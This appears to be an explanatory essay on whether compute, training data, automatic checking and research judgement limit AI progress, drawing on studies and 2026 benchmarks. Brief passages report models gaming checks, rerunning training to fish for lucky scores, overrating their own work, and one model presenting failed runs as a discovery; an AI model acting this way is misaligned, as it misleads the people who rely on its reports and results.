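Many useful ideas took little compute to test. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the original experiments. A team limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, could have developed about half of them. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight graphics processors, nearly 8,000 times fewer than OpenAI later used to train GPT-3. Nine of the 36 needed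 almost no compute, in several cases because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be checked without training a whole model.

Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But excluding nine innovations, the compute used to develop new ones grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar could buy grew only 1.3-fold. On that trend, a typical innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ operations, about three times as many as GPT-3's training. Some of this growth may have occurred because researchers had more chips rather than because they needed them.

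The estimates cover only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea, so they leave out failed ideas and most of the later work that confirmed ideas in large models. If nine ideas in ten fail, finding a good one takes ten tests on average. A small team can evidently have an important idea, but working out which of many ideas to use in the next large model may take far more computing power. However, researchers with fewer chips would probably have designed tests that needed less computing power.

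### A formula for labour and compute

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a formula that covers everything from perfect substitutes to perfect complements:

Y = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, L is labour (from people or AI), C is experiment compute, and a is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1. The number ρ sets how well one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so a ρ of 0.5 gives an elasticity of 2, and a ρ of −1 gives 0.5.

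Suppose labour and compute have equal weights and both start at 1, so output is also 1. AI then multiplies labour by ten while compute stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, output is the square of the average of √10 and √1. That average is 2.08, so output rises 4.3-fold. The table gives the increase for other elasticities.

| Elasticity | Ten times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
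|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of labour and compute. Cotra used this form to estimate labour uplift at Anthropic.

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, adding labour without adding compute can raise output only up to a ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.9, ten times the labour raises output almost as much as it would at 1, and output could eventually grow 512-fold. At 0.5, output could never more than double. Someone who says that compute will limit progress could mean either case, though the two allow very different amounts of progress.

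### An estimate from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity from AI companies' spending. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, though only the DeepMind data cover the whole period.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use twice as much compute per employee if the elasticity is 1, and four times as much if it is 2. If the elasticity is 0, the company will keep the same mix because neither input can replace the other.

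When Whitfill and Wu treated all research compute alike, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, meaning that when wages doubled relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose sixfold. If that is right, labour replaces compute easily, and AI researchers could speed up progress a lot without more chips.

Another version of the estimate uses the number of experiments instead of operations, assuming that useful experiments must grow in size with the company's largest training runs. Research compute then allows more useful experiments only if it grows faster than those runs. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative elasticities, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

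Both results reflect the same events. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as buyers do when one input can replace another. But models grew so fast that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. If the input that matters is frontier-sized experiments, companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, as they would if staff couldn't replace it.

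The data can't show which version is right, mainly because the companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed, although the frontier version is meant to measure how changes in that number affect progress. They warn that this could make the frontier version's estimate badly wrong.

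There are also fewer than 30 observations, each covering one company in one year, and models got larger at the same time as compute got cheaper and staff got more expensive. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need something like two companies that faced the same prices but trained models of very different sizes. Some of the other figures are rough because the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff and some wages come from job advertisements.

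The version that treats all compute alike relies on better data. But if it were correct, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't change the answer, and doing so changes it completely. Its elasticity also falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently, while the elasticity in the frontier version stays close to or below 0 in most of the checks.

Better data from those years still couldn't settle how much compute will limit progress in the future. The frontier version assumes that researchers don't get any better at predicting from small experiments what will work in large models. If AI makes them better at this, small experiments could replace large ones, and compute would become less of a bottleneck even if it was a severe one in the past.

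### Methods that work better at scale

Small experiments are a poor guide to scale-dependent methods, which save more compute in larger training runs. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues trained modern transformers of several sizes, transformers without the main improvements made since 2017, and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory.

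The improvements since 2017 helped by about the same factor at every size, and most of them helped only a little. The switch to transformers was different. To reach a modest level of performance, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer, but to reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the compute budgets of 2023:

| Change | Estimated saving in compute |
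|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's recipe for network size and text to Hoffmann's | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a small training run of 10¹⁶ operations, all the algorithmic progress of the period might have been worth only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give in a decade.

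If this is right, a shortage of compute would slow algorithmic progress in two ways. Once training runs stopped growing, companies would get no further gains from the scale-dependent methods they already had. They could also miss new ones, because a method that would work very well in a large run may look mediocre or even harmful in a small one.

Scale-dependent methods also make algorithmic progress hard to measure. Suppose a company invents nothing new and trains the same type of model every year with more compute. The model is a mixture of experts, a transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each word. The company's methods appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer, because there the compute savings stay at a factor of two.

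The large factors are extrapolations, because the biggest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain even if the estimated difference in scaling between LSTMs and transformers is off by 25%. But LSTMs might have done better with more careful tuning. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho's estimate, and better data or many small improvements could explain the gap. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

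Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2, which is some evidence against the claim that methods for small models have barely improved. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't have contributed to the fall. Faster chips may explain part of it, but probably not most.

### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that many methods are scale-dependent but doubts that this changes forecasts much. He considers a future in which AI improves algorithms, better algorithms produce better AI, and the cycle speeds up without more chips. Whether this could happen depends on the returns to research effort, which forecasters estimate from past algorithmic progress. If growing training runs inflated that progress, the forecasters' estimates are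 too high, because training runs would hardly grow during the cycle.

The size of the overestimate depends on how companies measure progress. Davidson imagines a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The company would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model with its 2025 methods, so its methods seem to have become 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company could train another model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, the methods have actually become 2.5 times as efficient.

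The correction is small because training compute grew only threefold between the two measurements. Comparisons with LSTMs are much more misleading because the compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, or several thousandfold between 2017 and 2023.

Davidson made up these numbers and is guessing that companies compare each new model with their methods from a few months or a year earlier. He asks companies to publish the data that would show how large the correction should be. The calculation also takes the 2026 methods as given. Researchers might not have discovered them with only their 2025 chips, and whether they could have depends on how well labour can replace experiment compute.

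### Better algorithms or more compute?

Anthropic says its recent gains have come mainly from better algorithms. Kaplan (2026), now the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

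According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an Anthropic employee has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that the figure applies to "most" of the models, so the strongest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits the rest of his statement if companies need a lot of compute to discover better algorithms, even when they don't use much more of it to train each model. The statement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic didn't need enormous training runs to make progress, but little evidence of how much progress the company could have made with fewer experiments.

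OpenAI has also published evidence of faster progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted a fixed set of code after their initial training. Since early 2026 the models' errors have been falling about seven times as fast as they did from 2022 to 2025. Better methods, more training compute or better data could each cause this, so the trend alone can't show which did.

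METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent speed-up and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Allowing for these extra chips reduces AI's share to less than half.

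Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If Anthropic's algorithms are improving 2.8 times as fast as before and experiment compute stayed on its previous trend, labour must have grown 6.5-fold. If experiment compute grew as much as labour, each needed to grow only 2.8-fold.

This argument is about what Anthropic had reason to do. Anthropic has begun to publish how it allocates its compute, which may eventually make the argument easier to test. What counts as AI's contribution is also somewhat ambiguous. If the company bought more chips for experiments only because AI had given its researchers more to test, METR could reasonably credit AI with part of the result.

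### Chips, electricity and data centres

Compute can keep growing only if companies have chips, buildings to put them in and electricity to run them. In October 2026 data centre construction was still brisk, but many projects were in trouble. The Week's *Data centers* (2026), a digest of press reports, lists shortages of workers and gas turbines, limited grid capacity, slow permits and local opposition.

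In New Mexico, regulators blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply a large project called Jupiter, and Oracle issued a legal notice to protect itself in case of delay or cancellation. Google stopped work on two data centres in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review. Permits were also delaying a Microsoft project in Michigan. First-time developers are building almost half of the planned capacity in the United States, and some of them may have promised more than they can deliver.

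Goldman Sachs estimates that only 50% of planned data centre capacity may be built in the near term. Even so, a company that plans to quadruple its capacity in a year, but adds only half of what it intended, would end the year with 2.5 times as much. A temporary holdup in construction causes only a one-off delay, while a lasting shortage of turbines or grid connections could slow growth every year.

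AI companies are also spending billions to secure scarce memory chips. Chris Bryant, a Bloomberg columnist, warns that they could end up with more chips than their working data centres can hold. In that case, making more chips would add little computing power. More energy-efficient chips would still help, because companies could do more computing in the data centres they already had.

### How slower compute growth would affect capability

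If compute grew more slowly, companies couldn't increase the size of their training runs as quickly, and methods that depend on scale would bring smaller gains. Researchers would also have fewer chips for experiments and for running the AI agents that help them.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the combined effect of slower training runs and fewer experiments. In their model, a time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments. If training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, then:

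growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + k) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, and k is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of experiment compute. Growth is measured on a logarithmic scale, so doubling every year is half as fast as quadrupling every year.

Suppose compute has been quadrupling every year and k is 1, so algorithms have also been improving fourfold a year and effective compute has grown 16-fold. If compute growth slows to a doubling each year, algorithms improve only twofold and effective compute grows only fourfold. A time horizon that used to double every seven months would now double every 14. The slowdown in algorithmic progress would take effect over months.

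Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's forecast of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On that forecast, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it would reach a one-month horizon seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

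To check part of their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, since the models in each family used the same methods. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with training compute in roughly a straight line, with some levelling off among the largest models. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it can't show that progress in algorithms depends only on experiments. They assumed this partly for simplicity, and the assumption rules out AI researchers making up for a shortage of chips.

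METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted a milder effect: limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but more investment in algorithms would make up for part of the loss. It also suggested that progress would speed up if AI could replace research engineers.

The events of 2026 partly test these views. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues used, capability can accelerate for long only if the growth of compute also accelerates. Anthropic's models began to improve faster without a matching change in the growth of training compute. Either Anthropic's experiment compute grew faster, as Tadepalli suspects, or labour can replace compute better than it does in the model. If labour was the main cause, companies could use AI to make up for some of the data centres they fail to build.

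## Data, checkable goals and research judgement

A company with plenty of computing power might still be held back by a shortage of good training data, of goals whose success a computer can check, or of judgement about what is worth trying. These shortages are linked. A model can produce its own training data if a computer can check its answers, but otherwise somebody has to judge them.

### The shortage of text

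Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in a network multiplied by the amount of text it is trained on. Hoffmann's recipe increases both equally, so a company with 100 times the compute should train a network ten times as large on ten times as much text. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the amount of text a company needs will double every year and grow about a thousand times in ten years. Companies already train models on trillions of words, and people don't write fast enough to keep up with that growth.

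This calculation is too pessimistic if training runs stop growing so quickly. Anthropic's recent progress hasn't depended on enormous training runs. Companies can also train on good text more than once.

But text can be scarce in one subject while it is plentiful overall. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of research skill, gives the example of a researcher who has to choose 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion. The pool covers nine languages, with 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu. Giving every language an equal share would mean using the Zulu text between four and five times. The pool also contains a lot of spam, cookie notices and machine-translated pages.

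AI researchers seem to worry less about data than about computing power. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Computing power came up as a possible limit on automating AI research in 11 interviews, and data in five. One researcher at a leading company could see no limit except perhaps data, which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

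### Learning from answers that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning requires problems and a way to mark the answers, but nobody has to write out the solutions. A model might attempt the same mathematics problem 16 times while a program compares each answer with the correct one. Training then strengthens whatever led to the correct answers. For software, the checking program runs the model's code against a set of tests.

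This can work even if the model usually fails:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, 16 attempts have a 15% chance of producing at least one correct answer, and 500 attempts have a 99% chance. So a company can use computing power to generate successful examples, provided its model succeeds occasionally. A model learns little from problems it always solves or never solves, so the company also needs harder problems as the model improves.

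The marking has to be quick. A program can check 500 short answers in moments, but a person would need two working weeks to mark 500 answers to a single essay question at ten minutes each. This favours mathematics, where a program can compare answers with the correct ones or check proofs in Lean, and programming, where it can run tests on the code. Games are also easy to score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, though this may reflect general improvement more than training on games.

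Progress is uneven even among subjects where answers can be checked automatically. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares models on subject-specific versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Automatic checks make fast progress possible, but companies still choose what to train for.

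A model can also learn to satisfy the check without doing the job. A program might pass every test but handle only the cases in those tests. When Jaffe and Sherburn looked for cheating in their own experiments, the most common violation they found was training on the data meant for measuring progress.

### When models can produce their own data

Genewein and colleagues think companies may get past a shortage of good data relatively smoothly by training models on data from the models' own interactions with simulations and the real world. They also think it plausible that AI is already improving the training data for later models.

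How well this works depends on how well the company can filter the results. Suppose a model answers 10,000 hard questions and gets 10% of them right. An automatic checker that accepts every right answer and one in 1,000 wrong answers would keep 1,000 right answers and nine wrong ones, so over 99% of the new data would be correct. Now suppose there is no automatic checker, and another model grades the answers. If it accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, it would keep 900 right answers and 2,700 wrong ones, which only reduces the share of wrong answers from 90% to 75%.

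Model-generated data can therefore replace human data most easily in formal mathematics, well-tested software and accurate simulations. Models may also be able to tidy up existing text, because the information is already there. It is much harder for them to produce good examples of business strategy or research plans. A model also cannot generate facts that nobody has recorded, such as the result of an experiment nobody has run. It would have to get them from the world, which for an experiment means waiting for it to finish.

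### What sped up in Epoch AI's study

If automatic checking matters this much, checkable work should have improved faster than other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, which scores models on how accurately their submitted code works.

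The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity. They then checked how well each predicted the next six months, added another result and repeated the process. This is a better test than finding the curve that best fits all the data, because a flexible curve can fit past results closely and still predict badly.

The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across all three, the best fit was one straight line for older models and another for reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in steps. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. Several other curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

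Scores on the WeirdML V2 benchmark showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in reinforcement learning. The benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

Epoch AI warns that the three faster measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so other work may not have sped up as much. The warning is reasonable, but the study doesn't test it, because none of the four measures covers work that is hard to check. WeirdML V2, whose trend stayed steady, is also a programming test that a computer scores. Its trend is better evidence that progress depends on what companies train for than that it depends only on how easily answers can be checked.

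### Work that people have to grade

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, and people graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements.

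*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of both. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A benchmark index can evidently fail to reflect a large difference in how useful two models are at work.

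On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying which findings mattered. In October, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about what those models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style but still put far too much into a chart.

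The models in the November round also rated their own work above better human work. This is a problem for any plan to have models filter their own data. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought AI would reach a key threshold for improving itself once it could evaluate and rank its own answers. Models can often do this in mathematics, but these results suggest they can't yet do it reliably in open-ended work.

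A score of 65% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the work is automated. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier requirements, and that an employee who submitted any of this work would have had to revise it. But the test slightly understates what models can do, because it leaves out tasks they can already do. Epoch AI removed a basic charting task, for example, once Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The best score also rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, if the two rounds are comparable.

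AI has also improved at freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare AI's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the share of projects on which the best model did at least as well as the professional rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. AI still falls short on most of the projects, but progress has not stalled.

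The lowest scores come from a test of office projects that would take a person several weeks and involve reading thousands of emails, meeting transcripts and other files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of the projects. On 31 of the 91 projects, no model met half of the requirements.

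All-or-nothing scores like this can hide progress and then rise suddenly. If a project had 20 separate requirements, a model that met each one 84% of the time would get everything right in only 3% of projects. At 95%, it would do so in 36%. Real mistakes tend to occur together, so the actual numbers would differ. But a low score for perfect work doesn't necessarily mean that a model is decades away from doing it.

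Mollick (2026) thinks in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that AI is now almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. The remaining gaps are harder to describe than earlier problems such as simple errors and made-up facts. They may therefore be harder to train away, since a company can't write an automatic check for a fault that nobody can define.

### Having ideas and carrying them out

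In 15 of the 25 interviews, published in March 2026, researchers distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out. They often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate, and many thought AI lacked creativity. Two instead thought AI could easily produce many ideas, and that the hard part would be telling the good ones from the bad.

If those two are right, even an unlimited supply of ideas may not help much. Good judgement about which ideas to test, however, can replace a lot of experiment compute. Suppose one idea in 100 works. A laboratory that tests ideas at random needs 100 experiments for each success, however many ideas it has. If someone could recognise 90% of the good ideas and reject 90% of the bad ones, they would approve nine good ideas and 99 bad ones out of 1,000, and the laboratory would need 12 experiments for each success. If they could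 reject 99% of the bad ideas, it would need only about two.

A PhD student in the study thought this judgement would be very hard to automate. Most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, but models tend to learn what is typical of their training data. The student also pointed out that experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise important ideas.

The interviews are useful for understanding people's reasons, but not for estimating what most researchers think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may be unusually interested in the subject. The interviews also took place in summer 2025, when the best models had a time horizon of around two hours.

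A later experiment suggests that carrying out ideas is hard for AI too. Owen and Bye asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, working as agents, to invent a training method, and gave each 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 15% of the gain that people had achieved in a recent paper, or up to 35% before an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

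Newer models that had probably seen the paper in their training data still didn't match it. Owen and Bye conclude that execution remains a bottleneck, since these models didn't need to come up with the idea. But execution is hard to separate from research judgement. Fable 5.1 started to build the right method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. The cause might have been poor programming or poor judgement about when to persist.

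### How TasteVal measures research taste

Research taste is skill at choosing problems and experiments and at drawing the right lesson from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal, published in October 2026, to measure the part that involves experiments. It gives a person or model a fixed problem and tests how well they investigate it.

To keep taste separate from programming, the test divides the work between two roles. The Researcher, the model or person being tested, decides which experiments to run but never writes the code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The Researcher then chooses the next experiment. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time within 120 hours. The Researcher sees a score on one set of data, but the final result comes from a hidden set.

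Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that models can't learn the answers. The tasks include choosing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile instructions. Twenty-four human experts from organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford did 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject. They then worked under the same limits with the same Coder, and couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

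The main result is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs / chip time the model needs to reach the same score

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six attempts per task. The table shows some of the results.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
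| GPT-4 | 0.03 | not given |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| Best human attempt | 1 | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (seven tasks) | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |

Opus 5.5 outperformed the best human attempts and cost an average of $282 per run, compared with $9,123. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since then (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's score because results differ enormously between tasks.

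The quality of the models' final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout, without speeding up. This may be because progress on a problem usually slows with time. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40, and a model is always 0.1 ahead. The model reaches 1.0 in half the time, so its multiplier is 2, but its score after 40 hours is only 10% higher than the expert's. The faster trend is the right one for estimating how much chip time AI could save, but the slower one matters more to a company that wants better results than people can get, rather than the same results sooner.

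### What the models did well and badly

Jaffe and Sherburn also examined how original the models' work was. An AI reviewer with web access sorted 540 of the models' chosen solutions by whether they tuned a known method, combined several, modified one or invented something new. It found no inventions among them or among about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs.

The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their solutions, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined methods and 8% modified one. The models' lack of new ideas is therefore weaker support than it seems for the researchers who expected creativity to be the hard part. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, or the tasks may not require it. TasteVal shows that models can beat experts without new ideas, but it doesn't show whether models could come up with any.

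The models were worse than people at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest human researchers measured how much the score varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. People also usually changed one thing at a time, whereas Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment and so seldom abandoned an idea halfway.

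The models did much worse without a clear score. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn created "messy" versions in which the Researcher had to work out how to measure progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts had not attempted the messy versions, so models may compare better with people than these figures suggest. Both models lost a similar proportion, which suggests that models start further behind on messy problems but gives no sign that they improve more slowly.

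Another experiment did show slower progress. Models had to predict an experiment's score before anyone ran it, which matters because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to use chip time on it. Models have closed half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the last score will repeat and the best accuracy that chance variation allows. If the trend continues, they won't close 90% of the gap until October 2030.

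Jaffe and Sherburn list several ways in which their results could mislead:

| Feature of the test | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| The tasks are easy to check and need only one chip | Makes models look too good |
| Progress has a clear score, and nobody has to coordinate with other agents | Makes models look too good |
| They made only limited efforts to get the best out of each model | Makes models look too weak |
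| The best model cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert | Makes models look too weak |
| The test leaves out choosing which problems to work on | Makes progress look too fast |
| Gains so far came from tuning and adapting known methods, which may run out | Makes progress look too fast |
| Experiments run one after another, while companies run many at once | Makes progress look too slow |
| Companies may not yet be training models for research taste | Makes progress look too slow |

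The most important omission seems to be the choice of which problem to work on. A model that investigates any problem twice as efficiently as an expert is still a poor researcher if it picks problems that don't matter.

### A lasting bottleneck or a later one?

If judgement is a lasting bottleneck, models will keep getting better at problems with a clear score but will remain poor at choosing problems. Their gains on TasteVal should slow once tuning and combining known methods is no longer enough. AI companies would still need their best researchers to set the direction, and Amdahl's law would limit the benefit of automating everything else. If those decisions take up a tenth of the work, progress could be at most ten times as fast. It might speed up for a few years and then be limited by how quickly a small number of people can make those decisions.

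If judgement is just a bottleneck that AI overcomes later than programming, we should expect models to pass Epoch AI's staff tests one task at a time, their disadvantage on messy problems to shrink, and companies to begin letting them choose research projects. Chips would then become the main limit, because models with better judgement would learn more from each experiment but would still need to run experiments.

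Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of how quickly models' taste is improving into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how quickly AI will advance once it has automated programming. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance that improvements in taste alone would keep progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the recent trend will continue and that models will improve at choosing problems as quickly as they improve at designing experiments.

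The evidence favours the view that the bottleneck in designing experiments will come later. In summer 2025, many researchers expected skills like this to be hard to automate, but about a year later a model designed experiments more efficiently than experts on small problems. Models are also improving quickly at work that people have to grade, although they started from a much lower level.

Choosing research problems could take longer to automate. It can take years to find out whether a line of research was worthwhile, so there is no quick check and there are few examples to learn from. A company could train models to predict which past papers became important, but the number of important papers is limited, and the models' earlier training data might already reveal which ones they were.

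But AI only has to choose problems better than people do, and people often choose badly. For example, many AI researchers gave up on neural networks with many layers before computers were fast enough to test them properly.

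## Whether research gets harder faster than research effort grows

Even if AI learned to do every part of AI research, progress could still slow. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. But better AI would also do more research, and progress would speed up only if the amount of research grew faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

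In 1965, I. J. Good described a machine that far surpasses people at all intellectual activities, but he didn't mention this condition. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he thought such a machine could design better ones, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow (recounted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Cunningham and colleagues reply that an explosion might not follow, because the machines could run into the same diminishing returns as people.

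### Steady progress and falling productivity

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from economics. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Research productivity is the growth that each researcher produces. Bloom and colleagues found it falling everywhere they looked. Their main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the industry fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

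Chip density rose steadily because the industry kept hiring more researchers, so a graph of density would not have shown that research productivity was falling. At today's productivity, a research staff the size of the one in the early 1970s would need about 36 years to double chip density once.

A similar decline could be happening in AI despite its steady progress. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that, each year, algorithms became about three times as efficient, while staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before, even though progress has sped up.

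The burden of knowledge is one possible reason for the decline. Another is that each idea can be discovered only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which helped a lot but can't help again.

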